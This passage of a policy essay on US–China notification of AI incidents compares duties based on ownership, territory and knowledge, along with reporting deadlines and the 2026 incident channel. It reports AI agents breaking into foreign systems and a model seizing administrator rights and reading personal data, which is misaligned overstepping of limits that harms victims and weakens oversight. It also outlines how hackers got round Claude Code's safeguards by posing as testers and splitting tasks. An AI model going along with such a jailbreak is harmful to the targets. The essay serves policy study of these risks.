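A government can report a break-in by a company's agent only after hearing about it. This limits ownership as a basis for the duty to report, even though it seems the obvious one when a company can stop its own agent from breaking into a foreign computer. In the Medicare case, OpenAI wrote directly to the Australian agency, and the prime minister complained directly to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, according to AFP. The US government played no part in either exchange.

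Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, argues that companies such as OpenAI hold almost all the evidence a victim needs, which gives them great power over the response. OpenAI also knew how to reach ministers in Australia, where it had hired a lobbying firm in July and its representatives had been coordinating announcements with ministers' offices. Stone wants the law to require disclosure.

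OpenAI had even less reason to report two earlier intrusions. In May its agents hijacked a German wiki site and RubyGems, a platform for programmers, and OpenAI said nothing until outside researchers found out. The company probably had no legal duty to disclose either case, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article. If Washington had promised to notify Berlin of such incidents, it would have owed a report on something it could not make OpenAI reveal.

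A company also takes a legal risk by reporting its own mistake. The Australian inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). An American company whose agent had entered a Chinese ministry's computers would have more to fear, especially if it had staff in China. It would probably ask Washington to send the notice, but then the company's mistake would start to look like a US government matter. The two governments could promise not to use a notice as evidence against the company that supplied it. Victims might object, though they could still bring a case using their own records.

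### A foreign user: the espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organizations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets in several countries, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

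The hackers had told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. They also divided the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. The hackers chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in, while Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Claude sometimes reported stolen passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results.

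Anthropic could see this because the hackers were using its service, and their sustained activity eventually exposed them. Over the next ten days it investigated, closed accounts as it found them, notified affected organizations "as appropriate" and worked with authorities it did not name. A victim might have noticed a break-in, but only Anthropic could see that the same customers were attacking all 30 targets. However, it could not see what they did with tools other than Claude.

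To trace an incident like this, an investigator has to identify the model, the account that used it, the people behind the account and, if they were working for a government, which one. Anthropic's records were good evidence for the model and the accounts. Anthropic also stated "with high confidence" that the hackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group, but The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) pointed out that the company did not explain how it had identified them or name the 30 targets. Anthropic may have wanted to protect its methods and the victims, but outsiders had no way to check the most serious claim in its report.

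Anthropic published its findings on 13 November. The next day a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about them, wrongly describing Anthropic as the target. The spokesman, Lin Jian, said he was not familiar with the details and dismissed "groundless accusations". He added that China opposes hacking, fights it under the law, and rejects "vilification and smears under the pretext of cybersecurity" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025*, 2025).

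Anthropic's report was a useful warning to other companies, and Anthropic had little reason to keep quiet about a group it believed was working for a government. For Beijing, though, the report was a public accusation from an American company. If the hackers were criminals working on their own, China was the state best placed to arrest them, but the report gave it an accusation to deny instead of account details to investigate. If they worked for the Chinese government, a private notice with those details would have shown the government which accounts Anthropic had found.

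Under an ownership rule, the United States would have had to notify the governments of the countries where the targets were. A territory rule would have put the duty on the United States, where the model presumably ran, and perhaps also on China if the users were there. No government will report its own spies under such a rule. A duty to notify is therefore poorly suited to misuse by foreign states and much better suited to misuse by criminals, but the developer may not know which it is dealing with when the first notice is due.

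Beijing makes similar accusations. In October 2025 its Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency of hacking China's national time center, according to Fortune (2025). Officials on both sides are used to reading technical reports about hacking as part of a political case against them.

### Stolen and published weights

If thieves copy an American model's weights and run the model in China, a rule based on ownership would require the United States to report attacks it may know nothing about. The developer may know that the weights were stolen, but it has no record of who is using the stolen copy. A rule based on territory would give the duty to China, which can order the machines shut down but may not know what they are running. It would make more sense for the developer's government to report the theft, and for any government that later finds the model in use to report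 that separately.

Washington would find a theft notice easier to send if it suspected a criminal gang than if it suspected Beijing. On 8 September 2026, three American agencies, including the FBI, accused four Chinese AI developers of "distilling" American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. The agencies said the companies had done so "likely with Chinese government awareness". La Nación's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) quotes the Chinese Foreign Ministry's reply urging Washington to avoid "unfounded accusations or smears". This dispute would have complicated a theft notice sent that week, even if the thief had nothing to do with China.

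An ownership rule gives absurd results when a model's weights are published. Suppose criminals in Ohio download a Chinese company's model, run it on rented computers there and attack a bank in Shanghai. Under an ownership rule, China would have to notify the United States of an American attack on a Chinese bank. The Chinese developer cannot know who downloaded the model or switch off their copy. The American police can act against the attackers, so the United States should have to notify China once American officials know of the attack.

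The developer's government could still usefully report a dangerous flaw that the developer found after publication. Such a report would be more like a product recall than an incident notice, because nobody would have done any harm yet.

### A third country

In Ruhl's scenario, a runaway system comes from a third country's laboratory, so a rule based on ownership or territory would not require the United States or China to report it. The third country would know the most and be best able to act, but it would not have signed the agreement. A rule based on knowledge would at least require the United States and China to tell each other what they had found out.

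Either government might resist reporting an incident at a laboratory in a third country. If the laboratory were British, Washington would want to speak to London before notifying Beijing, and London might ask it to keep the matter quiet. If American spies had found out about a laboratory elsewhere, a notice could expose them. A workable rule would let a government withhold its source. It would also give the third country a short time to send its own notice first, unless the danger was immediate.

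An attack can also pass through a third country that has nothing to do with it. In August 2025 a Chinese industry association accused the US government of attacking China through computers in countries including Germany, South Korea, Singapore and the Netherlands, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on cases of cyberattacks* (2025). If the accusation was right, these four governments would have had to report, under a territory rule, attacks they had not carried out and probably could not see. A server's location is useful to whoever has to switch it off, but it is much weaker evidence of who is responsible.

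Of the three rules, only the one based on knowledge gives a sensible answer in every case, provided that the state where the system is running must also help stop it. Its weakness is that a government can avoid having to report most incidents by never asking its AI companies about them.

### What the law expects of a company's home state

International law does not normally treat a private company's act as the act of its government. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for private conduct mainly if it directed or controlled the conduct, or later adopted it as its own. There is no evidence that the US government ordered OpenAI's agent into the Medicare portal, so the intrusion was not an American act under these rules. A notice about a similar case could state that it is not an admission of responsibility, which might make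 government lawyers more willing to approve it.

But a state can be responsible for failing to control companies. Due diligence requires a government to take reasonable steps to prevent serious harm to other countries, but not to guarantee that none will occur. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice applied this duty to climate change. A state may be responsible if it fails to take the regulatory and legislative measures needed to limit private companies' emissions, according to a passage in ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025). Völkerrechtsblog's *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* traces part of this duty to customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a particular treaty.

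The Court's opinion was advisory and concerned greenhouse gases, so applying it to AI requires an analogy that governments can dispute. The harm must also be significant. Reading some files on an old statistics portal would probably not qualify, but shutting down a city's electricity might. HSF Kramer's *Defining State Obligations in a Warming World* adds that a state can be responsible without proof that its failure caused a particular loss. To obtain compensation, however, a victim must show a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus". China might therefore be able to argue that lax American rules were unlawful but still recover nothing for a blackout.

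An older case deals directly with a failure to warn. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and dozens of sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. In 1949 the Court still held Albania responsible, because Albania must have known about the minefield and had not warned the ships. But it also said that a state's control of its territory does not by itself mean the state knows about everything there.

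The Corfu Channel judgment supports a knowledge rule but also shows its limits. Albania watched that stretch of coast closely, so the judges could infer that it had seen someone laying mines. It would be much harder to infer that Washington knew what an AI agent had done when the agent's own developer took weeks to find out. Due diligence partly closes this gap, because a government has a weaker excuse for not knowing if it could reasonably have required its companies to report. After the incidents of summer 2026, no government with a frontier developer can easily call such intrusions unforeseeable.

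In 2015 a UN group that included American and Chinese experts agreed on a similar norm for computer networks, that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for wrongful cyber operations. The norm is voluntary, and governments disagree about whether due diligence binds them in cyberspace. None of this law specifies whom to notify or how soon, so an AI agreement could add both.

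### Whether regulation has to come first

Sara Al-Sayed, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, thinks a government channel would achieve little while companies can keep their governments uninformed. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026), a November essay, makes the comparison with the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which carry notices about state actions from the state that took them and understands them. The United States regulates AI companies lightly, and some of the 2026 incidents became known only because companies reported themselves. Al-Sayed calls a channel on this model "pointless" without regulation and corporate accountability.

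Al-Sayed also worries that a channel between states would draw attention away from the companies. Two governments could exchange messages about an intrusion while the developer whose poor safeguards caused it faced no consequences. The worry is reasonable, since the commission that handled complaints under the 1971 agreement met in private. An AI agreement could address the worry by stating that notifying another government never replaces reporting to the victim or to a regulator.

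Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, also wants mandatory reporting, together with the power to investigate serious incidents. Arnold has said that voluntary company reports "have proven insufficient".

Elmgren and Koh, by contrast, would start the channel now rather than wait for better domestic reporting. On the American side, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation already has agreements to test major developers' models before release, so an engineer at one of those companies has someone in government to call.

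A channel would not be pointless without mandatory reporting. OpenAI sent the Medicare notice even though no law required it to. The notice was late and badly addressed, but it was accurate enough for the agency to find the weakness. A channel could carry a similar voluntary report to Beijing. It could also carry a warning from a victim, even if the victim's country does not regulate AI developers.

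Al-Sayed's criticism is strongest where a government has to reply to a query. If China asks whose agent is inside a Chinese power company, the State Department can forward the question to American developers, but without the power to make them search their records, it can report only what they choose to tell it. A reply that nothing had been found would then mean very little, and Chinese officials would know that. The two governments can sensibly open a channel before they have full reporting laws, but each needs at least the authority to order an urgent search, which requires much less legislation than a complete system of AI regulation.

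### Can a notice without attribution calm a victim?

Elmgren and Koh's rule against attribution would have kept Anthropic's accusation against China off the channel, where it would only have started an argument. But attribution also includes acknowledging that a system is one's own, and a victim who suspects an attack needs that acknowledgment.

Suppose engineers at a Chinese power company find an AI agent in their control network one night. If the US government tells China only that an AI system of unknown origin may be active there, Chinese officials learn little except that the Americans know about the intrusion, which could easily make them more suspicious. If it instead names the American company that owns the agent and explains that the agent escaped from a test and will lose its access at 2:15, the engineers can check whether it does.

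They would read either message with suspicion. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking abilities (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. Other governments are suspicious too. Cory Alpert, a former Biden White House official, writes in the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* that Australia would have assumed a deliberate attack if a Russian or Chinese entity had entered the Medicare portal.

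There is weak evidence that admitting fault helps. On 9 September 2026 Anthropic disclosed the January intrusion by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Wu (2026), in *美企披露又一起AI模型侵入第三方系统事件*, reported this the same day for Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, using Anthropic's website. Wu described how the model had taken administrator rights, changed settings and read someone's personal information, and then gave the company's explanation. Wu did not suggest that the US government was involved. Ten months earlier, China's Foreign Ministry had answered another Anthropic disclosure by talking of smears. The obvious difference is that Anthropic blamed China in 2025 and its own model in 2026. But Anthropic did not identify the victim, and Beijing might have reacted very differently to a break-in at a Chinese ministry.

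An agreement should therefore ask the sender to name its own country's system if it can, say so plainly if it cannot, and leave accusations against other states to diplomats. Even a good notice will leave the victim with some doubt. If the agent disappears at 2:15, the Chinese engineers know that somebody in America could stop it. They still can't rule out that the US government sent it, because a government that had ordered the intrusion and feared discovery could have written the same message. Their own records of what the agent did would help them judge. The American account would fit if the agent had searched the network for the answer to a test question, but would be much harder to believe if it had spent the night copying instructions for shutting down the grid.

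## How fast notice must come

The message about the agent in the Chinese power company would help most if it arrived well before 2:15, when the agent was due to lose its access. The 1971 agreement required notice "immediately" but set no limit in minutes or hours. For nuclear weapons, a missile's flight time gave a rough deadline. AI incidents have no similar deadline, since some could be over before anyone picked up a telephone and others come to light months later.

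### The nuclear clock

A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia. A missile launched from a submarine near the coast can arrive in less than ten minutes. In the 1970s the Pentagon thought it could get a short message approved and delivered to Moscow within five minutes.

If American officers needed ten minutes to establish that someone had launched a land-based missile by mistake, the notice would reach Moscow about 15 minutes into the flight, with another 15 left before the explosion. With the same delay, notice of a mistaken submarine launch would arrive after the explosion. It would still be worth sending, because Soviet leaders would then be deciding whether to retaliate.

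Accidents that didn't involve a missile launch allowed more time for notice. Gorbachev's message about K-219 probably took about a day to reach Reagan, which was soon enough. Negotiators could leave "immediately" undefined partly because both sides knew roughly how quickly each kind of accident could become dangerous.

### Minutes or months

Nobody has that kind of experience with AI. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*, a Reuters story from September 2026, describes a case that would require very fast notice. American and Chinese experts say that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, the victim's government might have minutes to decide whether its rival had attacked. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University adds that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country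 might mistake the response for an attack.

In January 2003 a computer worm called Slammer, which involved no AI, infected most of the vulnerable computers on the internet within about ten minutes. An AI agent that has to study each network before breaking in would probably spread more slowly, but many copies could work at once.

The intrusion by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 is at the slow end, since Anthropic found it about seven months afterwards. When a notice is already that late, another day makes little difference to the risk of war, but it may still matter to the victim if the weakness hasn't been fixed or someone's data is exposed.

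### What companies must report at home

The speed of an international notice depends partly on the deadlines companies face at home.

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer discovers a "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority such as the police |
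| New York's RAISE Act | The developer determines that such an incident has happened, or learns enough to believe so | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority |
| EU code of practice | The developer learns that its model was involved in a serious incident, or has good reason to suspect it | 2 days for grave disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | The European AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
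| China's cybersecurity incident rules | A network operator becomes aware of an incident above the lowest of four grades | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 2 hours for central government bodies; 4 hours for others | The responsible agency and the police; the body's own cyberspace office; the provincial cyberspace agency |

California's deadlines (statute text on CounselStack) have applied since January 2026, and the law's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, according to CalMatters (2025). The rules in New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) take effect on 1 January 2027, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher.

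The two states define a critical safety incident narrowly and in almost the same words. GCSP lists the theft of model weights among the events that California's law covers, but a theft counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The same condition applies to loss of control. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Most of the intrusions of 2026 hurt nobody, so California's law probably didn't require OpenAI and Anthropic to report them.

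Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) distinguishes two reporting duties in the AI Act. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, while Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The deadlines in the table come from the code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with Article 55. As reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the code counts cyberattacks and theft of model weights as serious breaches even if nobody is hurt. It allows more time to report a death than a disrupted power grid, perhaps because the disruption may still be spreading.

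OpenAI had recorded the Medicare intrusion by 12 August. If the code's five-day limit had applied from then, OpenAI would have had to report the intrusion by 17 August, 24 days before it emailed the Australian agency. But the report would have gone to Brussels, and the code would not have required anyone there to tell the Australian government.

The American state laws have the same gap. California's officials "may" send reports to the federal government, after considering trade secrets and national security, and New York's office may send them to other government bodies. Neither law sets a deadline for passing reports on. A report filed on day 15 could satisfy California's law while the State Department still knew nothing about the incident.

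China's deadlines are much shorter, partly because they apply to whoever runs the affected network in China, not to the developer of the AI system that caused the incident. Under the rules translated in China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, if an American AI agent disrupted a Chinese power grid, the grid's operator would have an hour to report it. If the incident was serious enough, the agency that received the report would have half an hour to alert the national authorities.

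Chinese officials could therefore know about the attack 90 minutes after the operator noticed it, while the American developer still had days left to report it under its own state's law. US officials might first learn of the attack when their Chinese counterparts angrily asked about it. They would then need to find the right developer quickly, and a 15-day reporting deadline for companies would not help them do that.

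### Adding up the delays

The next table covers two invented incidents. In the fast one, an American company's agent starts shutting down parts of a Chinese power grid. In the slow one, the company discovers while searching old logs that its agent has altered records at a Chinese bank. Figures with an asterisk are assumptions. The others are the legal limits above and the 48 hours reported for the US–China defence line. Both incidents are also assumed to meet the legal definitions.

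| Step | Fast, existing arrangements | Fast, prepared in advance | Slow, existing arrangements | Slow, prepared in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company detects the incident | 30 minutes* | 30 minutes* | 60 days* | 60 days* |
| Company tells its government | 24 hours | 15 minutes* | 15 days | 3 days |
| Government decides to give notice | 3 hours* | 15 minutes* | 7 days* | 1 day* |
| Government reaches the other side | 48 hours | 5 minutes* | 2 days | Same day* |
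| Total | 75.5 hours | 65 minutes | 84 days | 64 days |

The existing arrangements would allow more than three days to pass before notice of the fast incident, though people would probably give it sooner. A company that saw its agent turning off a foreign city's lights would surely telephone someone that night.

The 48-hour period is also less rigid than it sounds. Elmgren and Koh write that a call requires 48 hours' advance notice. According to an Associated Press story in The Standard, the 2008 agreement on the line gives the other side 48 hours or more to respond to a request, but doesn't stop senior officials from talking at once. Both sides still have to want to talk, however, and War on the Rocks recounts that Beijing has kept American callers waiting before.

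The total would be higher if the company sent its 24-hour report to a local police department, as it lawfully could, instead of straight to Washington.

Even the 65-minute notice would arrive too late to stop something that spread as fast as Slammer. It could only help afterwards, while Chinese leaders were deciding whether the blackout was an act of war. To prevent the damage, the company would have to detect and stop its agent sooner. OpenAI conceded in August that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the Hugging Face hack, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

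Detection matters even more in the slow case. Finding the altered records in 30 days instead of 60 would save 30 days, while better arrangements after the discovery save 20. If a treaty deadline starts when a company learns of an incident, the company may also have a small reason not to look for incidents.

GCSP suggests a common reporting window of about 72 hours. For the bank, this would be a clear improvement on California's 15 days, but it would be nearly useless for the power grid. The European code sets shorter deadlines for incidents that may still be spreading, which seems better suited to AI, although its shortest limit of two days is still too long for a notice meant to prevent retaliation.

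### A short first message

Much of the time after detection goes into finding out what happened, and some of that work can wait until after the first notice. China's rules let an operator that cannot yet explain an incident send a partial report. This first report covers the organization and systems affected, the time and place, the nature and extent of the damage, and the operator's response so far. The rest is due within 24 hours, and a full analysis within 30 days of the incident's resolution. California and New York let developers amend their reports. The European code calls for updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution.

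Two governments could adopt the same practice without much argument, since officials and companies on both sides already follow it at home. But a rival may take an error in an early notice for a lie. Jiang's proposed hotline would let a government say that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. In the first hour, a government will often be able to say honestly only that it is still investigating.

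An agreed form would save more time, as the ATOM codes did. The European Commission published a standard form for serious AI incidents in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The form follows the code of practice, under which even the initial report should include the chain of events that led to the incident. An official with fifteen minutes cannot write the account that a company can write in five days.

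California asks only for the date, why the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. That is about the right length for an emergency notice between governments, but it omits the two items the recipient would want most: whether the system is still running and whom to call.

### Who may send it

Requiring the President's approval made sense for the ATOM messages because the President would already have been on an emergency conference call. It makes less sense for notice of an incident that happens overnight and involves an AI agent unknown to the White House.

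Elmgren and Koh want notices to reach technical staff without first going through political officials. Technical staff could also send notices directly. For example, a duty engineer at a government AI institute could tell a Chinese counterpart which network addresses to block without waiting for senior officials to wake up.

Governments would worry that an engineer might reveal a secret source or admit something that lawyers would rather dispute. They could reduce this risk by approving in advance a list of facts that engineers may share, such as the time of the incident, the network affected, whether the system is still running and how to block it. Questions about who was behind it would go to diplomats. A Chinese commander might not trust an engineer's word that the US government had ordered nothing, so a senior official would still have to call. By then, engineers in China could already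 be using the technical message to limit the damage.

The engineer also has to know whom to ask. New York's law will help a little, because it requires each large developer to name a first, second and third contact for inquiries from government bodies. Those contacts need to answer at night, but the law does not explicitly require this.

### Automated alerts

A monitoring program could send a warning abroad within seconds of detecting a problem, without involving an engineer or official. Only an automatic warning would be fast enough for an attack that spreads in minutes, but the program would also send many false alarms.

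In Anthropic's wider search of its old transcripts, the first scan flagged 2.3 million transcripts for each serious incident the company found. Anthropic wanted that scan to miss as little as possible, and an alert meant for China would use a much stricter test. But even if the monitor wrongly flagged only one task in a million, a company whose agents carried out a million tasks a day would send China one false warning a day on average. Chinese officials would soon stop reading the warnings.

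In June 1980 American officers could check NORAD's false warnings against satellite and radar data. A Chinese official who received a false AI alert would have no comparable way to check what was happening inside an American company. If the alert also went to an automated defence system, it might set off the exchange Jiang fears.

It would be safer for automatic alerts to go to a duty officer in the sender's country, who would look at the evidence and then send the notice. This might delay the notice by ten minutes. A direct automatic link could still carry test messages, so both sides would know the line was working.

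### Regular exchanges for slow problems

A fault discovered months after it did its damage seldom justifies immediate notice, and neither does a model that is gradually becoming less reliable. Such problems fit naturally into the routine exchanges that Elmgren and Koh want between emergencies.

Companies will soon supply some of the material that a government could use in a twice-yearly meeting with its rival. New York requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another agreed schedule. California also has a confidential route for such summaries. Before using the summaries in a meeting, the government would remove trade secrets and anything that would help an attacker.

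The meetings would probably work better if officials kept them separate from arguments about blame. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation and nuclear power. They found that few systems try both to learn from accidents and to punish those responsible, because people who expect a fine are less willing to report. The US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary reporting programs for different groups of aviation workers. The IAEA has separate reporting systems for nuclear power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors, so there is an international precedent for sharing lessons when there is no emergency.

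A regular meeting can also give officials an excuse to delay reporting bad news. An official who learns in February that an AI agent entered a foreign hospital's computers may wait until the June meeting to report it. If the hospital is still exposed, it needs to know at once, whatever timetable the two governments have agreed on.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

In a joint statement published on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had found these "in recent months" while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the US government. The companies did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They also withheld the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot tell how long the government had known.

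The findings are serious because governments, banks and ordinary people rely on this kind of mathematics to keep messages private and prove who sent them. But they did not require a response within minutes, since the weaknesses had always existed and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public. The remedy is to adopt newer standards that use different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

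The public announcements were hurried and confusing. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) traces the sequence. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on the newer standards, which turned out to be a separate matter. On Wednesday, the National Security Agency (NSA) called for replacement of the older cryptography to speed up immediately, citing private disclosures by AI companies. The same day, it joined two other US government offices in saying there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

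The Rupture Brief newsletter's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that a separate NSA notice called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. It also reports that bitcoin, which depends on cryptographic signatures, fell from about $59,600 at Tuesday's close to about $43,200 on Saturday afternoon. Readers had to work out for themselves that the statements were compatible, since a weakness can gravely endanger secret government networks without immediately putting anyone's bank account at risk.

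The United States told Britain's National Cyber Security Centre about the discovery through classified channels, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. There seems to be no public record that Washington told Beijing before the announcement.

Washington had good reasons not to give Beijing the details. Chinese spies might have used them to read American messages until American networks had switched to the new standards, and Chinese defenders might have used them to protect messages that American spies wanted to read. In July Anthropic had been much more open about an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explained that this research did not affect any system in use.

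An emergency AI channel would have been the wrong way to report the December findings anyway. The models had done what their researchers asked, nothing had malfunctioned or escaped, and no Chinese official was facing an unexplained attack. A routine message a day or two before the announcement could still have been useful. Without identifying any algorithms, it could have explained that the coming warning concerned old mathematical weaknesses rather than an attack under way, and given a contact for questions.

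## The US–China incident channel of September 2026

The United States and China agreed in September to set up a line for AI incidents, ten weeks before Anthropic and OpenAI announced their cryptographic findings on 5 December. Each government gave the channel one sentence in its account of that month's summit. Most of what has become public since then comes from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

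### From Beijing to New York

President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 produced an agreement to hold talks on AI, but its main practical results were two new boards to manage trade and investment. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* calls the boards "a management device", since the trade board seems to cover only "non-sensitive goods" and leaves out AI, advanced chips and Taiwan. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, credited the visit with moving the subject of AI into "a more pragmatic framework", while DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of specialist comments, refers to the "uncertain promise" of the new channels for dialogue.

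Trade officials also handled the AI talks. On 16 September, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that Washington was willing to raise AI at trade talks that weekend. Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, and on 20 September Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers, according to the Associated Press. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua mentioned only issues "relating to AI". A day later, Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. The negotiators had kept chip export controls out of the discussion.

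CNN published its story about the Chinese ship and the false AI report two days before Bessent's announcement. In *中美AI具体谈了什么？*, an essay on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, Wang Zhiyuan (2026) treats the near-boarding as the origin of the channel but concedes that neither government has linked the two. The dates give this theory little support, because Bessent had offered to discuss shared risks before CNN published its story. However, American officials had known about the ship since the spring, so the near-boarding may have influenced them privately.

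### The two governments' wording

The White House released its account of the summit late on 25 September, and China's State Council released its own the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints passages from both. The sentences about the channel are almost identical. Both say the governments agreed "to establish a bilateral communication channel", but the White House text refers to "SI incidents" and the Chinese text to "AI incidents".

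SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, according to the White House, the two countries had agreed to use the term. The Chinese government and Xinhua kept writing "AI". The difference is probably harmless, since the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. But an American official who wanted to keep an incident off the channel could argue that the model involved was far from superintelligent.

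The two governments also agreed to a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. According to the White House, they had "established" it and would hold the next exchange "by November". According to the Chinese text, they had agreed to establish it and would hold the next exchange "in November". Both accounts use the word "next", apparently because China's commerce ministry counted the New York talks as the first exchange.

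More importantly, Bessent's "notification mechanism" had become a "communication channel". A government that promises to notify its rival has to send a message when something happens, but one that agrees to a channel only has to make sure a message could get through. Bessent's condition about national security was also gone, and nothing had replaced it.

Beijing may have wanted the softer wording, or the officials may have run out of time. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by the Chinese state-media account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), offers some evidence for the second explanation. It quotes a person involved in the Chinese negotiations as saying that time had been very short and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November.

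There seems to be no signed text. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) said on 25 September that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. The White House published its fact sheet that night, but two matching summaries are still much less formal than the nine articles that Rogers and Gromyko signed in 1971.

### What was supposed to happen in November

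Yuyuan Tantian listed what the November exchange might settle. The two sides would first need to agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, what information to share, and what should happen if a side failed to report. The account argued that the arrangement needed more than verbal promises.

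This goes beyond the 1971 agreement, which has no penalties and no deadline in hours. If the post reflects official thinking, some people in Beijing want a stricter arrangement than Washington has described in public. But state media can float an idea without committing the government to it, and a government can demand penalties to make an agreement harder to reach.

Bessent gave the American account on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), he expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command. He also expected them to set up a direct channel through which either could promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models.

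The phrase "its models" suggests that the duty to notify would fall on the country a model came from. If an American company's agent were inside a Chinese bank's systems, Washington would have to warn Beijing, provided it knew. The duty would not clearly extend to China warning the United States, and in the Hugging Face case the victim noticed the intrusion before the developer did.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said the next day that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. His remarks in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should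 involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, do not mention the incident channel. The new agreement broadens a 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement would not have prevented the near-boarding of the Chinese ship, because people made every decision in that case, using a false report.

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. Wang had expected it in Shenzhen, so officials may have held it around the leaders' meeting. But on 24 November Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar, wrote in the Chinese business magazine Caixin that it was still due that month. Neither government seems to have published an account of what it settled. Abiri called the channel a good first step, but noted that it helps only after something has gone wrong. He wanted the two countries to discuss next what developers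 must do before releasing a powerful system.

### The channel compared with the 1971 agreement

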